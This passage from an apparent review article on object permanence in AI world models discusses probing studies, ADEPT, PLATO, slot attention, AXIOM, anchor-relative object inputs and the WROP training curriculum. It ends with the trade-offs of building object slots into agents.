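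In the belief probe, the predictor trained on randomly jumping objects kept a stationary hidden ball in 88–100% of scenes, although only the background had stayed still in its training scenes. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, with clips from a single drawing program, they can't separate learned persistence from familiarity with the program and a habit of copying. They haven't tried the two-version test on real footage of things going out of sight, or on the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions into account, which an agent would be more likely to use for planning.

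Training a model to predict features doesn't necessarily make it lose track of a moving ball, as the original V-JEPA 2 did. After further training on ordinary video, with the same kind of masks as before, the model kept track of the ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

### Where unseen objects lie

An agent that has turned away from a vase needs to know that the vase still exists and where it is. Yin and colleagues tested models for this knowledge using videos of walks through real rooms, in which the furniture stays still. They froze ten models, gave each the video so far, and trained a probe to predict the direction of an object that had gone out of view. The probe also received a description of the object, made from the model's features for the frames that showed it. A random guess would be 90° off on average.

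Fast3R, a model built to reconstruct rooms in 3D, had an average error of 33°, although it may have trained on some of the same rooms. VideoMAE's error was 36° and V-JEPA 2's was 45°. The other seven models were off by 56° to 71°. The models that did well were the ones from which a probe could also read the camera's position. That makes sense, because working out what is now behind the camera requires tracking how far it has turned.

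One control gave the probe only the current frame, which should raise the error if a model keeps track of the object. V-JEPA 2's error rose by 10°, but VideoMAE's rose by only 2°, which is within the margin of error. VideoMAE was the second-best model at pointing to unseen objects, but its performance apparently depended little on the earlier part of the walk. Its probe may have relied on the description of the object and on typical room layouts. Another control shuffled the earlier frames, which made almost no difference to any of the four models in this comparison, so even V-JEPA 2 does not seem to have been updating the object's position step by step.

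Yin and colleagues then trained a probe that chooses a movement towards a goal. Giving the probe a different goal turned the chosen movement by 30–46°, so the goal information affected the output. It did not improve the output, however, since the right goal brought the camera no closer than a wrong one did.

This result and the belief probe's are reasonably consistent. Yin and colleagues found that the encoder of V-JEPA 2 carries some information about an object that is out of view. Xie and Alanwar found the same for a ball in a box, and also found that the predictor makes little use of that information.

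### What these studies leave unprobed

Researchers can use probes to decode where a visible ball is and which way it is moving, what is in a closed box, and roughly where an unseen chair is. Sokoban is the only environment where they have shown convincingly that an agent acts on the decoded information, and nothing in Sokoban is hidden from the agent.

No study covered here trains an agent by reward, tests it with a hidden object and intervenes on its network. The Animal-AI tasks would suit such a study. Dreamer-v3 usually reached a ball in a shallow hole but almost never reached one in a deep hole, and its behaviour alone can't show why. A probe could check whether the agent's memory still encodes which hole the ball is in after the ball drops out of sight. If it doesn't, the agent has lost track of the ball. Otherwise, a researcher could edit the memory to indicate a different hole and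 see where the agent goes.

None of these studies probed for persons either. The closest was a probe in the earlier experiments that predicted which landmark an agent's partner would end up covering, but knowing where a partner will go is very different from knowing its interests. Researchers could start by training a probe on the warehouse agent to tell people from crates, using the simulator's record as labels, and then testing it on people without orange vests. If the probe still worked, they could edit the agent's activity to represent a crate as a person and see whether the agent goes around it.

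A probe could find a category of things that the agent steers around. To find out whether the agent represents being hurt as bad for the one who is hurt, a researcher would need correct labels to train the probe on. The simulator can supply only outward signs, such as limping and crying out, and a probe trained on those signs will detect those signs.

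## Training experiments: objects built in, learned from data or taught by curriculum

Training experiments test where object knowledge comes from by changing a model's design or training and measuring what it learns, whereas probes examine networks that are already trained. Researchers have built separate object representations into models, varied the video that models learn from, and trained models on scenes chosen to teach object permanence. Most of these models only process or generate video, but two projects trained agents to play simulated games for reward.

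### ADEPT's coarse objects

In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) built almost everything into their model, ADEPT. One network finds the objects in each frame, and another estimates their size, position, velocity and rotation. ADEPT represents large, thin objects, which usually act as screens, as flat boxes, and everything else as ellipsoids (stretched or squashed spheres). It represents a toy rabbit and a boot in much the same way, so it can handle shapes that were not in its training data.

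ADEPT keeps track of hidden objects with a particle filter. Each particle is one possible version of the whole scene, including whatever is out of view, with a weight *w* for how well it has fitted the video so far. A physics engine with some randomness moves every particle forward one step. The surprise at time *t* is

*S*ₜ = −log Σₘ *w*ₘ *P*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₘ)

where *o*ₜ is what the networks report from the new frame and *s*ₘ is the scene in particle *m*. A clip's score is its highest surprise at any moment.

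An ordinary physics engine never makes a ball vanish, so if a ball did vanish, every particle would be wrong and the filter could not recover. ADEPT therefore adds or removes an object in a particle, or changes an object's velocity, with very low probability.

Suppose a ball is behind a screen. Particles that still contain the ball have a total weight of 0.99, and those that have lost it have a total weight of 0.01. The screen drops and the floor is empty. If that view has a probability of 0.001 when the ball is there and 0.9 when it is gone, the overall probability of the view is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.01, and the surprise is 4.6. Had the ball been there, the surprise would have been about 0.1. The particles without a ball now carry 90% of the weight, so ADEPT produces a high surprise score and then treats the ball as probably gone.

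The networks learned from 1,000 simulated videos of objects moving without collisions. The test had 1,512 videos based on infant experiments, all with unfamiliar objects. Smith and colleagues compared ADEPT with three networks that did not represent objects separately. The table shows how often each model rated the impossible clip as more surprising than a matched possible one, where chance is 50%. The last column uses the best of the three networks in each row, which favors them in the comparison.

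| Impossible event | ADEPT | Best other network |
|---|---|---|
| An object appears behind a screen | 77% | 63% |
| An object vanishes behind a screen | 83% | 52% |
| A screen rotates through an object, which then reappears | 73% | 84% |
| The same, but the clip ends after the first rotation | 79% | 81% |
| An object jumps from one screen to another | 79% | 77% |
| An object crosses between screens, then turns out to be two | 80% | 82% |
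| An object gets past a hidden stretch too quickly | 76% | 60% |
| An object passes through a wall | 68% | 52% |

ADEPT averaged 79% and the best single network 63%. Only ADEPT beat chance in all eight scenarios. It came close to human accuracy in six of them when compared with 60 people on 64 of the clips. After retraining on the physically possible clips from IntPhys, ADEPT scored 73% on the object permanence part of that benchmark, against 65% for the best of the other networks.

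ADEPT's failures come from the same coarseness that helps it with new shapes. In some clips, an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall, but ADEPT's particles kept it on the correct side. The two positions were close together, and the model measures distance without regard to the wall, so it treated the mismatch as a slight visual error. ADEPT is also weak evidence about learning, because Smith and colleagues gave it a physics engine, while the models it was compared with had to learn how things move from 1,000 videos.

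### PLATO and the undivided code

PLATO, a 2022 model from DeepMind, learns how objects move but doesn't have to find them, because the simulator supplies a mask for each frame showing which pixels belong to which object. One network compresses each of up to eight objects into a code of 16 numbers. A second network, which has memory, predicts each object's next code from that object's history and its interactions with the others.

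The researchers compared PLATO with "flat" models that compress the whole scene into one code. One flat model used a code of 16 numbers, so its predictor had as many parameters as PLATO's. The other used 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. The researchers trained all the models on 300,000 two-second simulated videos, then tested their surprise at violations of five physical concepts. The impossible clips contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames as the possible ones, so a model with memory of only the previous frame could not beat chance.

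| Concept | PLATO | Flat model, 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep their features) | 66% | 49% |
| Directional inertia (a ball bounces off at the right angle) | 73% | 69% |

The two models are closest on directional inertia, the only one of the five tests in which nothing is hidden. Separate codes seem to help most when the model has to remember something hidden.

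PLATO also beat chance on three kinds of ADEPT clip without retraining, including 97% on a version of the drawbridge. It still averaged 75% when its predictor had trained on only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours. The 28 hours understate the experience it needed, because the network that produces the codes had trained on all 300,000 videos. With an untrained predictor, PLATO showed no surprise effect, so separate codes aren't enough without learning how objects behave.

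Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote an editorial to accompany the PLATO study, told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far", and that the model based on research with babies did far better. The comparison partly supports her, but PLATO differed from the flat models in its input as well as its design, because only PLATO received the masks. The masks also keep the same order throughout a video, so PLATO doesn't have to match the ball in one frame to the ball in the next. When the ball goes behind a screen, its place in memory stays reserved, which already provides a good part of object permanence.

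PLATO's designers reply that masks alone can't explain the result, since the 2019 IntPhys baselines also used them and failed on hidden violations. They also report that the gap between PLATO and the flat models was much smaller in early trials, when the training videos resembled the test. This informal evidence suggests that built-in objects help most when test events differ from those in training.

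### How slot attention finds objects without labels

Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to learn the division that PLATO gets from the simulator. It works on a picture as follows:

1. A network turns each patch *i* of the picture into a list of features, *x*ᵢ, that includes its position.
2. The method creates a fixed number of slots. Each slot *s*ₖ is also a list of numbers, and all of them start as random draws from the same distribution.
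3. A learned formula gives every patch a matching score *m*ᵢₖ with every slot. The patch then divides itself among the slots: *a*ᵢₖ = exp(*m*ᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*m*ᵢⱼ). With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second 12%.
4. Each slot takes the weighted average of the patches it has won and uses this to update its own numbers.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually three times. A slot that has won some green patches now matches green patches better, so it wins more of them.
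6. A decoder draws a partial picture from each slot separately and combines them. Training reduces the difference between the result and the original.

Each patch's shares must add up to 1, so the slots compete for each patch. A slot can store only a limited amount of information, so it usually works best to give each one a part of the picture that is easy to describe by itself. In simple scenes, those parts are often objects.

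However, the training objective rewards an accurate picture and does not require each slot to represent an object. One slot may represent a ball together with its shadow, and two may split a patterned wall between them. The method also divides only what is visible. For video, designers commonly start each frame with the slots from the previous frame, but once a ball is behind a wall, no image patches show it, and its slot may start to represent something else.

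### Object slots in agents that play games

In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) gave an agent simpler slots. AXIOM learns from pixels and reward without a neural network. Each slot is a blob with a position, colour, width and height, and AXIOM assigns each pixel to the blob that explains it best. If no blob explains a pixel well enough, AXIOM adds a new one.

A second part of the model sorts blobs into types by colour and shape. A third learns a shared set of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. A fourth predicts which motion comes next and what reward follows, partly from the distance to the nearest object. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge nearly equivalent rules. It plans by simulating many action sequences and favours those it predicts will bring reward or new information.

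Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten small games against Dreamer-v3 and BBF, an agent that learns quickly without a world model. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. AXIOM had the highest average reward on six games, in some by a wide margin (206 on Hunt, against 6 and 4), and tied for the highest on two. It scored below both rivals on Cross and Drive, although the researchers describe it as better or on par in every game. The merging matters a great deal in some games. Without it, AXIOM's reward on Hunt fell to 48, because what it learned about one place on the screen no longer carried over to others.

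Halfway through some runs, the researchers changed every object's shape or colour. AXIOM coped with new shapes. When the colours changed, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behave, so its score dipped before recovering. The researchers could prevent the dip by setting AXIOM in advance to identify objects by shape alone.

The games suit AXIOM's design because everything in them is a plain shape in a single colour, which makes a coloured blob an object almost by definition. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the model's assumptions instead of having it discover them. They report no test of whether AXIOM keeps track of objects that are hidden from view.

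An agent can do worse with a perfect list of objects than with raw pixels. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) built such a list for 13 Atari games by reading each object's type, position and velocity from the game's memory. On a scale where 1 is human level, an agent that learned from pixels scored 0.69. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, scored 0.54 with the list of objects.

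The list gave positions on the screen. In the game Asterix, the player collects cauldrons, and a cauldron five units to the right calls for the same move anywhere. In screen coordinates, though, a player at (1, 0) with a cauldron at (1, 5) looks quite different from a player at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). The agent has to learn the same response again in each place. The researchers instead gave every position relative to one chosen object, the anchor:

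*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*_anchor

Both cauldrons are then at (0, 5). When velocities were treated the same way, the same transformer scored 1.10. Much of its extra gain over a simpler network came from a few games, including Asterix. Shifting the whole scene on the screen halved the score of the agent that used screen coordinates but barely changed the other agent's, because the subtraction cancels the shift.

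The gain depends on the choice of anchor. In a game of tag, the agent caught its target 1.8 times per episode when using absolute coordinates. It caught the target 22.4 times with itself as the anchor and 20.7 times with the target as the anchor, but only 1.4 times with a fixed landmark and 0.7 times with an irrelevant moving object. Derstroff and colleagues chose every anchor by hand and assumed perfect object detection, so people decided what the objects were and which one mattered most.

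### Learning from infants' own video

V-JEPA has no object slots, and after training on ordinary video it picked out the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. Infants learn from different visual input, which they partly choose by where they look. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, from December 2025, tests whether a network learns physics better from video of what young children see. The researchers trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then tested it and three other networks on IntPhys 2.

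| Network | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Infants' head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Infants' head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours of mixed video | 52% |

People scored 96%, where chance is 50%. The researchers conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough. They suggest that children learn physics partly by relating what they see to their own movements, and recommend training on video paired with records of motion and action.

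All four networks scored near chance on IntPhys 2, so the test was too hard to show whether networks learn more from one kind of footage than another. The network trained on 128 hours of instructional video did well on the original IntPhys, so a network can learn enough from video alone for an easier test. Networks trained on still images have since done far better on IntPhys 2, apparently without understanding physics, so its scores may not be a good measure of what networks can learn from vision.

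The infant video was also limited to 472 hours, which is about what a baby awake for ten hours a day sees in seven weeks. The researchers acknowledge that SAYCam covers only a fraction of what children see.

The suggestion about movement is still reasonable, and it would give an advantage to agents trained in simulation, which always have a record of the action they have just taken. But the study included no network trained with actions, and the Animal-AI agents had that information and still failed to find hidden balls. If movement helps, it probably does so only when training gives the agent a reason to use that information.

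### Teaching permanence with 150 kinds of scene

Zhang and colleagues wrote the lessons directly, as 150 programs that each generate one kind of scene. The project is called WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence). Ninety programs concern object permanence: things pass behind screens, screens pass in front of things, and containers close and move. Sixty concern solidity: barriers stop objects, supports give way, and objects collide. Each program produced 10,000 varied training clips, for a total of 1.5 million. The researchers animated the motion by hand instead of using a physics engine, so the accuracy of the lessons depends on their animation.

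A typical clip lasts five seconds. The model gets the first half and a text description and has to generate the second half, which contains the important event. In one scene, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable then turns halfway round. The correct continuation shows the cup now at the back being lifted to reveal the ball. A model that relies only on the ball's original position will put it at the front, as the commercial video generator Seedance 2.5 did.

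The researchers trained an existing video generator, Cosmos3-Nano, on these clips and called the result PWM-WROP. Then 20 people compared its videos with those of 13 other models on 300 new clips. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where the expected share of wins against a rival rated *d* points lower is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

PWM-WROP came third with 1,680 points, behind two models tied at 1,724. Those two can redraw the whole event, whereas PWM-WROP has to continue from the last frame. The next-best model with that constraint scored 1,457, so PWM-WROP should win about 78% of comparisons with it.

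The model did better on permanence than on solidity. It ranked first when a screen covered a still scene and third for objects in tunnels and in containers, but fifth for barriers and eighth for collisions. These rankings are rough because some rest on only about five comparisons per model. The raters also judged realism and fit with the text, so the ratings don't measure permanence alone.

Zhang and colleagues did not include the original Cosmos3-Nano in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the training changed. PWM-WROP's rank might be partly due to the model it started from. Zhang and colleagues note that they cannot attribute the whole gap to training because the architectures differ.

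The study also doesn't show that the gain carries over to new kinds of scene. The 300 test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so PWM-WROP had trained on thousands of turntables with cups before the test. Training of this kind can produce skills that transfer poorly. Melnik and colleagues report an example from PHYRE, a set of puzzles in which an agent places a ball so that two other objects end up touching. Puzzles solved in fewer attempts earn more credit. An agent trained by reward scored 77% on new versions of familiar puzzles and 37% on unfamiliar ones. The best later systems reached 86% and 56%.

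The smaller container curriculum taught V-JEPA 2 to predict a ball in a closed box, but training on similar scenes without containers raised its IntPhys score just as much, which is another reason for caution. A better test of WROP would hold out all 35 container programs from training and use them to test the trained model, the original model, and a copy trained on the same style of animation with nothing hidden.

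### What a designer gains and gives up

Built-in slots let designers tie an agent's goal to a particular object. To make an agent leave a vase alone, they can look for the slot with the vase's position and make the agent's score depend on that position. They can also delete the vase from its slot and see whether the agent still steers around it. Both are much harder in a network like V-JEPA 2, which spreads even one ball's direction over dozens of dimensions.

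A drawback of building objects in is that the designers choose what kinds of things the agent can represent. ADEPT has boxes and ellipsoids, PLATO has room for eight objects, and AXIOM sorts things by colour and shape. A puddle, a cloud of smoke or a heap of sand fits badly into any of these schemes. Some of what people care about also isn't an object. The warehouse agent might have one slot for itself, one for the door and one for the person in the cold store, and still have no variable for the person being trapped.

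With learned slots, training determines more of what counts as an object, so the designers can't be sure that any slot represents the vase alone. If the vase never leaves its table during training, one slot may represent both. An agent with a goal attached to that slot would then also treat moving the table as harm to the vase, and the designers might not notice until the agent refused to move the table.

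None of the models in these experiments has a slot designed for a person. An ordinary slot can represent a person's body, which is solid and persists as other objects do, and designers could add a variable for the person's goal, as in inverse-planning models. If Strawson was right that people don't form the concept of a person by adding a mind to a body, adding a variable for experience would not reproduce the human concept well. That variable would also be hard to train, because a model may represent a person's hidden pain incorrectly and still predict every frame and reward correctly.
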